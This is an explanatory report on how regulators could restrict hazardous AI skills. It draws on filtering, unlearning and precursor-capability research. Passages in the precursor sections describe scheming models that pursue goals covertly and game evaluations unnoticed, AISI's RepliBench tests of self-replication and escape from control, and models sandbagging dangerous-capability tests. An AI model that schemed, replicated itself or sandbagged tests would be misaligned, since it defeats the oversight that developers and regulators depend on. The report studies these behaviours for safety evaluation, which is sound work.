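The same correlations between general ability and restricted skills would appear in two very different situations, which Epoch AI calls the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In the deep world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, so a developer who improves it improves every skill. In the contingent world, abilities are separate and each needs its own training, but customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay to improve them all.

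A hypothetical example shows why the difference matters for a restricted list. A developer builds three models, each with ten times the general training and ten times the exploit practice of the one before. A regulator then asks what would have happened if exploit practice had stayed at the first model's level.

| Score | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | 20 | 40 | 60 |
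| Exploits, with growing practice, in either world | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Exploits, with practice held constant, in the contingent world | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Exploits, with practice held constant, in the deep world | 10 | 30 | 50 |

An outsider can observe only the first two rows, which have a perfect correlation. The restriction works completely in the contingent world and has no effect in the deep one. Real models are probably somewhere in between, and where they fall may differ from skill to skill.

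Developers have increased many things at once, so newer models tend to have more parameters and training text, more reinforcement learning and better software around them. The text may also contain more exploits and more biology. Ren and colleagues found that WMDP scores in biology and chemistry were slightly more closely correlated with training computation than with the general score. A partial correlation can control for computation, but not for differences in training data that nobody has measured.

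The correlation also depends on which models are compared. Epoch AI notes that METR's measurements cover models from 2019 to late 2025, and models so far apart will rank in the same order on nearly any test. Another benchmark in Epoch AI's collection covers only models since December 2024, whose order is less predictable. A high correlation over six years is therefore little help in predicting which of two models from this year with the same general score will be better at hacking.

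Separate indices for each field do not solve the problem either. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with 160 points in mathematics and 155 overall does as well in mathematics as expected of a model with 160 overall. That comparison can reveal an unusually strong skill. But the method rescales each field to match the general index, so equal growth on two indices does not mean the skills improved at the same rate.

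Epoch AI's analysis of benchmark scores contains some evidence for the contingent world. Besides the general factor, it found a smaller second component, which it named "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models were at one end of it. Those models were good at multi-step computer tasks but comparatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, which apparently did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. However, the component was only borderline statistically significant, and the analyst did not consider it strong evidence. Hacking is also much closer to a coding agent's work than mathematics is, so training on coding could improve exploit skills a great deal even if it improves mathematics little.

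Developers buy training tasks for particular industries, which also suggests that general training does not supply every skill. But they might buy these tasks even if each one improved many other skills too.

The analyst proposes looking for a benchmark of an unusual skill that models have not practised and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. But outsiders do not know what models have practised. A developer who had removed a hazardous subject from the training data would know that the model had not practised that subject. If the model's skill in it still rose with general training, direct practice could not explain the rise.

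## Experiments that remove one skill and keep its neighbours

Several research groups have trained models on data with one subject removed and neighbouring subjects kept. If general training supplied the missing skill, such a model would do about as well on it as a model trained on all the data. In most of these experiments it did much worse, and the gap usually widened as models grew. But the tests mostly measure knowledge, so they are weaker evidence about skills such as writing exploits.

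### Deleting a subject before training

Data filtering removes material on a subject before training begins. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, applied it to text about biological threats. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The stricter of their two filters deleted documents that contained at least two words from a list of technical terms, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in the final stage. The unfiltered model is a fair control because it was trained on the same number of tokens as the filtered ones.

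The researchers tested the models on the biology questions in WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge described earlier. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on these questions, compared with 25% for guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model rates each answer separately, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss in common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

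Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered medicine out of the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to keep biology, which overlaps heavily with it. One filter deleted whole documents. Another replaced individual medical words with a blank marker and excluded them from the training loss, so the model could still learn from the rest of the page.

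The largest model trained with whole medical documents removed from its data predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computation. When single words were removed instead, an unfiltered model could match it with one seven-thousandth of the computation. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models of this size scored close to chance. Removing single words slightly lowered their biology scores and left their scores in other subjects unchanged.

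Both filters had more effect on larger models. Unfiltered models got better at medical text as they grew, and filtered models improved more slowly, so more general training did not close the gap. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses or from examples in its prompt. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled some words, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective.

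### How much general training gives back

O'Brien and colleagues trained their finished models further on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats, and the filtered models' scores on the biothreat questions did not rise. Training on the same articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that retrains a finished model so that hazardous text disrupts its internal activity. Circuit breaking had only blocked access to facts that the filtered models lacked. A developer who blocks a restricted skill and then continues with permitted training may therefore restore it by accident.

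To strengthen the filter, the researchers had a language model rewrite biology documents so that their content was false, then trained the filtered models on them. This often raised the models' scores instead of lowering them. The researchers suspect that the biology-style text helped the models exploit clues in the questions. Permitted training could raise a restricted skill's score in the same way.

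General training restored more in an experiment with protein language models, which learn to predict hidden amino acids in protein sequences. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters after removing only viral proteins from the training data. This made the models worse at predicting viral sequences but hardly changed their predictions for other proteins.

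The researchers also asked the models to rank a protein's mutations by their effect, and compared the ranking with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 means that the two orders agree completely, and 0 means that they are unrelated. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 when the training data included viral proteins and by 0.071 when they were filtered out. Scaling up therefore gave the filtered models 36% of the improvement it gave the unfiltered ones, with a confidence interval of 13% to 60%. For non-viral proteins, the figure was 99%.

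That 36% resembles the spillover ratio defined earlier, but it averages over very different viruses. Filtering lowered the largest model's correlation by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family the unfiltered models predicted best, and by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. It also harmed predictions of viral fitness more than predictions of protein stability. Stability depends largely on chemistry that viral and non-viral proteins share, which may be why the models learned more about it from non-viral proteins.

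Fine-tuning on permitted data also helped. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered model on measurements of non-viral proteins alone, and its correlation for viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral tests that differed from the fine-tuning data, it closed 33%. But the same fine-tuning also improves an unfiltered model. When both were fine-tuned, the filtered model trailed by 0.091, compared with roughly 0.116 before, so most of its disadvantage remained.

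A model can also use a fact it never learned if somebody supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models, like the unfiltered one, answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence they tried worked against an attacker who combined supplied text with retraining. The test shows that filtering left the ability to read and apply a technical text intact. It does not show that a filtered model could use the information in a long project, because any careful reader could answer these questions from the abstract.

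### The price of retraining

Putting missing knowledge back into a filtered model takes little computation. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, filtered models withstood retraining on about 300 million tokens of biothreat text, more than ten times as much as models with other safeguards could withstand. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that such a run costs about $50. Restoring the missing knowledge to their own largest protein model took at most 24 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations), which costs less than $80. The computation needed rose with model size, and a model with 650 million parameters took less than 5 exaFLOPs.

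These prices exclude the cost of the data. Most of the relevant protein sequences are public, so an outsider would pay little for them. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, even though they are fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material. Filtering therefore protects best when the information it removes is scarce or secret.

### Unlearning and "concept bleeding"

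A developer has to choose what to filter before training, but can apply unlearning to a finished model, changing its parameters so that it loses a chosen skill. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training to raise the error on examples of that skill. In the earlier three-parameter example, debugging had the gradient (3, 4, 0) and exploits had (3, 0, 4). An unlearning step of size 0.01 raises the exploit error by 0.25 but also raises the debugging error by 0.09, because both skills use the first parameter.

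Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, calls this kind of damage "concept bleeding" and gives three causes. Harmless and hazardous tasks use the same technical vocabulary, the early and middle layers of a model represent them in similar ways, and single neurons serve several concepts.

Ronchetti's remedy is to remove the part of each change that would affect harmless requests. In the small example, this means subtracting the part of the exploit step that lies along the debugging gradient:

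(3, 0, 4) − (9/25) · (3, 4, 0) = (1.92, −1.44, 4)

The corrected step still raises the exploit error by about 0.22 and, to a first approximation, leaves debugging unchanged. Ronchetti applies the same idea to the signals that enter a layer. V contains the main directions of these signals when the model reads harmless requests, and every change to the layer's weights passes through a filter P:

P = I − V · Vᵀ

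P turns any signal that lies entirely in those directions into zero, so the change has no effect on it.

Ronchetti tried this on four open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy before and after unlearning by gradient ascent. WMDP-Cyber contains the computer-security questions from WMDP, and MMLU tests general knowledge in 57 subjects. Guessing scores 25% on both.

| Model | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
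|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.2-3B | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% |

Granite lost 77% of its advantage over guessing on the security questions and 73% on general knowledge, so the unlearning was hardly selective. The other three models kept nearly all of their advantage on both. When Ronchetti protected more of the harmless directions, Granite kept more general knowledge but also more hazardous knowledge.

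After unlearning, Qwen3.5-4B complied with 3.9% of hazardous requests, down from 22.5%. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers models toward refusing and does not erase the facts. The paper also reports that all four models still answered almost every harmless request from the same fields, but this measure counts an answer even if it is wrong. Granite scored 99.8% on it despite losing most of its general knowledge.

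That was one method tested by one author, and other methods may separate neighbouring subjects better. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) compared four approaches to removing medical knowledge from models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. One was RMU, a common unlearning method that pushes a model's internal activity on the unwanted subject in a random direction. Their own approach, suppression, filters medical documents out of the training data, then uses some of them once every 50 pretraining steps to raise the model's error on medicine. The table shows how much each approach raised the largest model's error on correct answers, compared with a model trained on unfiltered data.

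| Approach | Medicine | Biology | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Filtering single tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 |
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 |
| Suppression during training | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

All four approaches reduced skill in biology, and unlearning reduced it most. Suppression removed nearly as much medical skill as unlearning, with about half the damage to biology. It was also harder to reverse. To match the unfiltered model on medical text, the suppressed model needed 20 times as much additional training text as the filtered model, while the unlearned model needed only 1.5 times as much. Even so, the suppressed model needed only 2.1 million tokens, about 0.01% of the amount used in pretraining.

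The filtering results also qualify the trend that Rathi and Radford found. In Glarou and Jaggi's tests, document filtering raised the error on medical questions by between 1.24 and 1.39 at every model size, and the effect was no greater in larger models. Glarou and Jaggi measured answers to questions, whereas the growing gap that Rathi and Radford found was in predicting medical text. The benefit of scale may therefore depend on the test.

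### Skills in removable parts of a model

Developers might also want to offer a skill to trusted users and withhold it from everyone else. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a small module to each layer for each restricted subject. Training text on that subject always updates its module but only sometimes updates the rest of the network. Much of what the model learns about the subject therefore ends up in the module, which the developer can switch off.

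They tested this on a model with 800 million parameters and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a less common programming language. They trained it on 16 billion tokens of general data and 160 million tokens across the four subjects. The model did nearly as well as an ordinary one on general text. Switching off a module removed its subject about as well as filtering the data would have. This took one training run instead of five. They also trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As size increased, the gap widened on removed subjects but stayed small on retained ones.

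*Selective gradient masking* is a related method that confines what a model learns about a subject to chosen parameters. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that it removed biology from models trained on Wikipedia and damaged other knowledge less than filtering did, though it required some extra computation. The method also tolerates labelling mistakes. In a smaller test with two languages, very little of what the model learned from unlabelled examples leaked into the other parameters.

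Switching off a cybersecurity module may leave a model with skills that help it write exploits. The cybersecurity text in Roland's experiment consisted of research papers, and the score measured how well the model predicted such papers. The general data included a lot of ordinary program code. If that code teaches a model to trace a value through a program, the skill will form in the main network and remain there when the module is switched off.

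### Facts and procedures

The results fit the earlier suggestion that facts are easier to withhold than procedures made of common reasoning steps, because a fact appears in fewer documents. O'Brien and colleagues propose part of this explanation, as they suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge from a small share of documents but fails for general tendencies, such as writing toxic text. They do not discuss procedures, for which the best evidence is still Ruis and colleagues' study of which documents influence a model's answers.

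If the distinction is right, filtering should do less damage where a subject contains few facts of its own. Roland and colleagues trained models with 26 million parameters on children's stories, leaving out some kinds, such as stories about a deadline. A model can learn most of what it needs to predict a deadline story from other stories. The filtered model still predicted deadline stories as well as an ordinary model did after 65% of its training. When Rathi and Radford removed whole medical documents, the comparable figure for their largest model was about 3%. That model was about 70 times as large, so size may explain some of the difference.

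The experiment with abstracts in the prompt is consistent with this. The filtered models could answer once they were given the missing fact, so they had kept the procedure for using it. The protein results are mixed. Training on permitted proteins restored some of the skill at ranking viral mutations, but most of the disadvantage remained.

Medicine is a harder case for the distinction between facts and procedures. Exam questions about patients require reasoning from symptoms to a diagnosis, which is a procedure, yet the filtered models scored close to chance on them. One explanation is that the procedure is useless without the facts about diseases. If so, filtering can disable a procedure when the facts it needs belong only to the restricted subject. Filtering out facts would not help much with exploits, because ordinary programmers need most of the same facts about programming languages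 and operating systems as attackers do.

None of these experiments removed a procedure while keeping its neighbours. A regulator who restricts exploits could test this directly by deleting exploit code and descriptions of attacks from the training data, keeping all the debugging and code review, and measuring the model's exploit score with and without reference material in the prompt. If the reference material closed the gap to an unfiltered model, the filter would have removed only facts.

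### Which restricted skills a developer could withhold

Most restricted skills combine facts and procedures. The table gives a rough judgement of the mixture for each, since no experiment has measured it.

| Restricted skill | What filtering could remove | What general training would still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Specialized facts about dangerous agents | Reading papers, planning and troubleshooting experiments |
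| Nuclear weapons | Design information, much of it already secret | Physics and engineering calculations |
| Writing exploits | Known flaws and published attack techniques | Tracing data, debugging, trial and error |
| Automated AI research | Very little without harming ordinary programming | Programming, statistics, running experiments |
| Manipulating people | Manuals and examples of manipulation | Conversation and judging what people believe |

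Weapons skills rely most on facts, while AI research and manipulation rely most on procedures. Exploits are in between, because the attacker's last steps use specialized techniques that a filter could remove. But many of these techniques are public, so a user or a search tool can put a description of one in the prompt. Beam still showed some offensive ability after its developer had filtered out such material.

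The models in these experiments are far smaller than frontier models. The largest filtered model has 6.9 billion parameters, while Kimi K2.7 Code, from the earlier coding experiments, has a trillion. The filtered models also had none of the long reinforcement learning on mathematics and code that developers now give their best models. That training strengthens the kind of procedure that filtering is least likely to remove. A larger model would also be better at using a technical document in its prompt, so a filter that works on a small model could prevent much less in a frontier model.

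## Precursor skills: finding candidates by task analysis

A regulator can use task analysis to find the general procedures that a restricted skill depends on. An analyst breaks a restricted task into steps, identifies the skills each step needs, and marks those that developers may train freely. The marked skills are candidates for spillover capabilities, which are permitted capabilities whose improvement also improves a restricted skill.

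For the regulator who restricts exploits, the analyst could identify the task's steps from security engineers' accounts of their work or from logs of models attempting exploit exercises. The result might look like this example, in which the success rates are invented.

| Step | Main skill it needs | Status | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand what the program does | Reading code | Permitted | 95% |
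| Work out where it could go wrong | Forming hypotheses | Permitted | 60% |
| Check the idea by running the program | Using tools such as a debugger | Permitted | 90% |
| Keep track of the work after failed attempts | Persisting over long tasks | Permitted | 50% |
| Make the flaw serve an attacker's purpose | Specialized exploit techniques | Restricted | 20% |

If the steps are independent and the model has to succeed at all of them, it completes 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2, or about 5%, of attempts. Perfecting one skill divides this completion rate by the skill's current success rate. Perfect code reading would therefore multiply the completion rate by only 1.05, while perfect persistence would double it. Perfecting all four permitted skills would raise it to 20%, and only exploit training could raise it further.

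A skill can be essential to an attack but cause hardly any further spillover, because models already have it. The analyst should therefore look for permitted skills that the attack requires and that models are still weak at. These skills will change as models improve.

### Precursory capabilities and their zones

A precursor skill is a component skill that a model must have to do a restricted task. Pistillo and Stix (2024) developed the idea at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, they call such skills "precursory capabilities" and define them as "but for" skills, meaning simpler skills without which a certain action is impossible. In their example, a thief who wants to empty a vault must be able to pick locks, which takes precision, skill with tools and knowledge of how locks work. At a more basic level, the thief must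 be able to see or feel the vault and hold the tools.

They arrange precursors in a causal chain from basic skills to a dangerous capability, and divide the chain into zones by how close each skill is to a "red line". A red line is a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Their example is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. At the safe end, a model can reason about itself and achieve goals. Further along, it understands that others have power over it, and then that it is less likely to succeed if they discover its goals. Next, it can pursue goals covertly or lie about its abilities, and later it can do so under strong oversight. In the last zone, it can game evaluations without anyone noticing. Each zone depends on earlier ones. For example, a model cannot reason about undermining people's oversight unless it can reason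 about their ability to affect it.

The zones are meant to determine when developers share information and how governments protect it. Pistillo and Stix want developers to report a precursor as soon as internal tests reveal it, before they release the model. Developers often report much later. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 but did not publish its safety report until August. The reports would go to government AI safety institutes, most of which are not regulators, so developers would have less reason to fear legal consequences. An institute would protect information more strictly the closer the precursor is to the red line, and classify it if necessary. It would also warn institutes in other countries if they can keep the information secure.

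Companies had already published partial breakdowns of this kind. According to Pistillo and Stix, Anthropic's list of simpler steps towards dangerous autonomy included gathering resources, deceiving people and exploiting software vulnerabilities. One restricted skill can therefore be a precursor to another. OpenAI's list included problem solving, which is so general that most permitted training aims to improve it.

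Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, argues that precursors would also make better triggers for companies' safeguards than existing capability thresholds. OpenAI's 2023 framework, for example, referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons. Observers could reasonably disagree about what that means, but they would more easily agree on whether a model can do a small, well-defined task. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) adds that a common list would give different developers the same early-warning signs. But the scheming diagram in these papers is only an illustration, and neither paper tests whether models acquire the skills in the order shown.

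### Tests of skills upstream of self-replication

The UK institute, AISI, tracks the capabilities that models would need to escape human control, including self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself across the internet. AISI's benchmark RepliBench tests models on the precursors of self-replication: obtaining a model's parameters, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping access to it. Its tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require.

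Across 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5%. By summer 2025, two models had success rates above 60%. The strongest models did best at the early stages of replication (obtaining money and computing power) and struggled to copy a model onto new computers and maintain access. The tasks are simplified, and a real attempt would also have to go unnoticed. AISI has seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

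A model's average score across stages is a poor guide to how often it completes the whole chain. If a model succeeded at four stages 90%, 80%, 30% and 20% of the time, its average would be 55%, but it would complete all four in only about 4% of attempts. A regulator needs the score for each stage to see which ones limit the model. In self-replication, some of the skills that models are weakest at may be permitted. Installing software on a rented server and keeping it running is ordinary system administration, and developers have commercial reasons to train models for it.

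AISI charts its results for "basic precursor skills" separately from those for simplified versions of self-replication and AI research. Separating the results lets testers check whether a supposed precursor improves before the dangerous capability does.

### A map of chemical and biological capabilities

Task analysis can also show what a set of tests covers. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a framework that measures a model's hazardous knowledge, its resistance to a persistent adversary, and how usable its harmful answers are. They tested 12 commercial models on chemistry and biology, and sorted their test materials into 18 classes of weapons-relevant capability.

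Of the 3,773 knowledge questions, 3,469 (92%) fell into two classes called "general enabling", one for biology and one for chemistry. These questions cover the science a person needs before learning anything specifically hazardous. The other 304 concerned particular hazards.

The 92% describes this question bank and doesn't measure how much weapons skill comes from general science. Jin and colleagues took the questions from scientific benchmarks and a Chinese college entrance examination, so general science was bound to dominate. They also used a language model to help sort the material. Six of the 18 classes, including production and delivery, had no knowledge questions, although other parts of the test covered them.

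The general questions helped predict hazardous knowledge. The models ranked in almost the same order on the 304 hazard questions as on the full bank, with a correlation of 0.93. But they scored an average of 3.8 points lower on the hazard questions. On the 138 questions closest to misuse, one model scored 16.8 points lower than on the full bank. A regulator who tested only general science would have ranked the models fairly well but overestimated their knowledge of hazards.

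Like the earlier correlations across finished models, this one does not show that more general science training would raise a model's hazard score. It also mainly reflects chemistry, which accounts for 265 of the 304 hazard questions.

### Why a necessary skill can be a poor warning

Reading is necessary for writing exploits, but also for answering e-mail. Pistillo and Stix recognize that some skills have more uses than others. In their example of the thief, hand-eye coordination serves many purposes and lock-picking far fewer, but both are precursors under their definition.

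The value of a warning depends on how many harmless models also set it off. Suppose a regulator expects one in ten new models to be able to write working exploits, and uses a cheap precursor test to decide which models should take an expensive exploit test. The odds that a model has the restricted skill are 1 to 9 before the precursor test. If the model passes, they become

new odds = old odds × h / q

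Here h is the share of exploit-capable models that pass the precursor test, and q is the share of all other models that pass it. If the skill is strictly necessary and the test is perfect, h is 1. If 95% of the other models can read code, passing a code-reading test raises the chance that a model can write exploits from 10% to only 10.5%. Passing a test for a precursor that 20% of the other models have would raise it to 36%.

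If a precursor skill is strictly necessary, a model that fails a test of it can't have the restricted skill, however common the precursor is. But the test is of little use when every current model passes. In a small cybersecurity trial by Jin and colleagues, three models each answered more than 98% of 75 knowledge questions correctly. One was GPT-3.5-Turbo, first released in March 2023. AISI found that models at the end of that year succeeded at fewer than 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks. A warning based on those questions would have gone off long before models had much practical hacking skill, and could not have distinguished later models from one another.

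Many skills are not necessary, because another skill or tool can take their place. A thief who can't pick locks might drill through the door or steal the key, and a debugger can make up for a model's weakness at tracing data, as described earlier. Pistillo and Stix write that a thief with lock-picking skills is "more effective" than one without, which is a weaker claim than their "but for" definition requires.

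The formula can allow for substitutes. Suppose only 60% of models that can write exploits pass a precursor test, because the others use a different method, and 20% of models that can't write exploits also pass. A pass then raises the chance that a model can write exploits from 10% to 25%. A failure lowers it to about 5%, so the regulator can no longer treat failure as proof of safety.

One response is to define the precursor by what a step must achieve. "Finds the cause of a crash by any method" covers both reasoning about the code and experimenting with a debugger, so it is more likely to be necessary than either skill alone. But a larger number of harmless models will also meet a broader definition, which raises q.

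The analyst may also miss an entire route. The table for exploits covers only the case where the model finds the flaw itself, but a user could describe one in the prompt. A model could also try thousands of inputs without first forming a good hypothesis. Pistillo and Stix took inspiration from event-tree analysis, which nuclear engineers use to trace how an accident could unfold. But nobody designed a language model's way of solving a problem, so the analyst doesn't know its parts the way engineers know the parts of a reactor they designed.

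Testers can look for models that fail the precursor test but still write working exploits. If they find one, either the skill is unnecessary or the test measures it badly. Reading the logs of the successful attempts should help them tell which, and could reveal a way of writing exploits that the task analysis missed.

### Choosing useful precursors

A useful precursor is specific enough that most models without the restricted skill also lack it. Testers can measure it reliably, and it appears early enough for a regulator to act. If a regulator needs six months to test a model and put safeguards in place, a precursor that appears two months before the restricted skill is too late.

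These requirements conflict. Basic skills appear early but are common, while the skills nearest the red line are specific but leave little time before it is crossed. The best candidates are therefore probably in the middle of the chain. The table gives a rough judgement for exploits.

| Candidate | Specific to exploits? | Easy to measure? | Early enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading code | No | Yes | Current models already have it |
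| Persisting over long tasks | No, most long projects need it | Yes, but tests are expensive | Probably |
| Finding the cause of a crash | Partly | Yes, by comparison with an engineer's diagnosis | Probably |
| Triggering a known flaw | Yes | Yes, a computer can check | Perhaps not |

Finding the cause of a crash is a better candidate for a spillover capability than triggering a flaw, because it is clearly permitted and close to the restricted task. Every model in the Chrome tests described earlier could trigger a flaw, so that skill did not distinguish Claude Mythos Preview from the weaker models. Triggering a flaw may also be a restricted skill already, depending on the wording of the list. Statistical and experimental tests are needed to determine whether training a model to find the causes of crashes raises its exploit scores.

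Tests also have to measure degrees of skill. A model that finds the cause of 90% of crashes would contribute much more to a long attack than one that finds 20%, even though both have the precursor skill. Scores depend on elicitation as well. AISI raised a leading model's score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points by giving it better instructions and tools.

One advantage of testing permitted skills is that it might reveal when a model is deliberately underperforming on direct tests of dangerous ones. Models can do this when instructed to, while scoring as well as usual on harmless tasks, so a high score at diagnosing crashes might be a reason to suspect a low exploit score. This would fail if the model recognized the purpose of the harmless test and underperformed there too. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests and found no model openly reasoning about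 underperforming on purpose, though its method could have missed some cases.

Agreeing on a list of precursors could take a long time. Pistillo acknowledges that experts may disagree about which skills lead to catastrophe, that any list will be incomplete, and that it will need frequent updates. An international standard typically takes about three years to develop. If the length of hacking tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about 200-fold in that time, and testing for many precursors on the first draft would be as uninformative as testing whether a model can read. Pistillo also considers the objection that defining existing thresholds more precisely might be easier.

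He proposes that an industry group such as the Frontier Model Forum start with the precursors experts already agree on, and that standards bodies build on that work. He cites SERT, a tool for rating the energy efficiency of computer servers, which a smaller consortium developed before it became part of an international standard. But AI models change much faster than servers did, so a list of precursors would need revision far more often than SERT did.

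## Statistical and experimental tests for spillover

Task analysis can suggest that debugging is a spillover capability, but a regulator needs measurements to confirm it. The regulator can cheaply compare the scores of existing models, or train models specially for an experiment, which is expensive but much more reliable. Every method needs a fixed test of the restricted skill, and the regulator should choose that test before anyone sees the results.

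### Screening across models

To screen for spillover from debugging to exploits, a regulator can check whether models that are better at debugging than expected from their general ability are also better at exploits than expected. Testers need a debugging score, an exploit score and a general score for each model, all from runs with the same tools and number of attempts. They do not need the model's parameters or training data, although the developer may have to switch off refusals.

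An analyst predicts each model's debugging score from its general score and subtracts the prediction from the actual score. The analyst then does the same for exploits. The correlation between the two sets of differences is the partial correlation, which also follows directly from the three ordinary correlations:

partial r = (r_DE − r_DG · r_EG) / √((1 − r_DG²) · (1 − r_EG²))

D stands for debugging, E for exploits and G for general ability. In an invented example with 20 models, debugging and exploits have a correlation of 0.90, which looks like strong evidence of spillover. But debugging has a correlation of 0.93 with general ability, and exploits have one of 0.92:

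(0.90 − 0.93 × 0.92) / √((1 − 0.93²) · (1 − 0.92²)) ≈ 0.31

To find the margin of error, the analyst converts this figure to z = ½ · ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 4) for n models and one control. Here z is 0.32 and the standard error is 0.25. Converted back, the 95% interval for the partial correlation runs from about −0.17 to 0.67. That range includes both no relationship and a strong one, so the regulator can't decide from this screen. If the estimate stayed the same, the regulator would need about 42 models for the interval to exclude zero. The estimate is also fragile. If both skills had a correlation of 0.95 with general ability, the partial correlation would be −0.03.

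The general score must exclude the debugging and exploit tests. If it were the average of the two, any model that beat its predicted debugging score would fall short of its predicted exploit score, and the partial correlation would always be −1. Averaging the two tests with other benchmarks also distorts the result, but less. Suppose ten benchmarks, including these two, all correlate with each other at 0.7 solely because of general ability. The correct partial correlation is 0, but a general score that averages all ten gives −0.11, which could conceal real spillover. Leaving out the two tests gives +0.11, because the other eight benchmarks measure general ability imperfectly and some of its effect remains. With 30 other benchmarks, that error shrinks to about 0.03.

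*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) compares models' general capability with their errors on laboratory protocols. As a precaution, it leaves one of its protocol tests, ProtocolQA, out of the capability score, though the score still includes other biology tests from the same collection.

The result also depends on how finely researchers control for general ability. *SkillEval* (2026) estimates models' mastery of individual skills and checks the estimates against new questions. With one overall score as the control, the average partial correlation for 41 skills was 0.35. It fell to 0.135 with five benchmark scores as controls, and to 0.021 with 38 subtask scores. When the researchers shuffled questions between skills within each benchmark, the average was still 0.22 with the overall score as the control. A regulator can run a similar check by calculating the partial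 correlation for pairs of skills that nobody expects to be related.

Twenty models provide less evidence if several come from the same developer, because related models share data and methods. Across the 45 models compared in *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), model family explained 85% of the variation in average scores and the number of parameters explained 41%. An analyst can repeat the calculation leaving out one family at a time, as *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) does for 17 families among 29 models. If the result depends on one family, it may reflect that developer's choices.

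Comparable scores can also be scarce. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) had usable scores for only 7 to 10 models on each outside benchmark, partly because frontier developers had not published results for the same settings. With 10 models, the interval in the example would run from −0.45 to 0.81.

Even a clear positive result from a screen could reflect a developer's decision to train both skills rather than spillover, so the regulator should use screens only to choose which candidates to test first.

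### Experiments that add or remove training

The most direct experiment compares a model given the permitted training with a matched control, which is the comparison that defines spillover. In an ablation, the tester instead removes the candidate training from the full mixture and compares the resulting model with one trained on everything. Both experiments require training software, computing power and a detailed record of the training data. A regulator could run them on an open model, but would need the developer's cooperation to run them on a frontier model's own data.

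A tester who removes some training data has to replace it with other data, and the choice of replacement affects the result. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) removed standalone program code from a collection of 10 trillion tokens and used more of the other material to keep the total the same. Including the code lowered mathematics scores by 14.38%. That compares code with the mathematics and other text that replaced it, so it doesn't show that code damages mathematical skill. Earlier studies had found that code improves reasoning, but they counted explanations mixed with code as code, whereas Zhao and colleagues kept those explanations in both versions. A regulator who tests "debugging" should specify what material counts as debugging and try more than one replacement.

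Another possible control is to remove an equal amount of material at random. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) did this with small models learning arithmetic. The model solved 148 of 200 test problems after random removal, 126 without simple facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, and none without worked examples. The worked examples had the same format as the test, so part of their effect may have come from format rather than arithmetic.

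Lee and colleagues also found a gap that appeared only after some in-domain training. They pretrained one model on web text and another on program code, with no arithmetic in either. Control models without arithmetic training solved none of the 200 problems. After the same 800 steps of arithmetic training, the code model solved 130 and the web-text model solved 26. These models had only 86 million parameters, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about frontier models, but the result is a reason to measure S(f) as well as S(0).

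The tester also has to search the permitted data for restricted material. Training on *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025), a collection of mathematical web pages, raised programming scores as well as mathematics scores. Its developers found millions of samples with code snippets and attribute the programming gains to them. A tester who assumed the collection contained only mathematics would have reported those gains as spillover.

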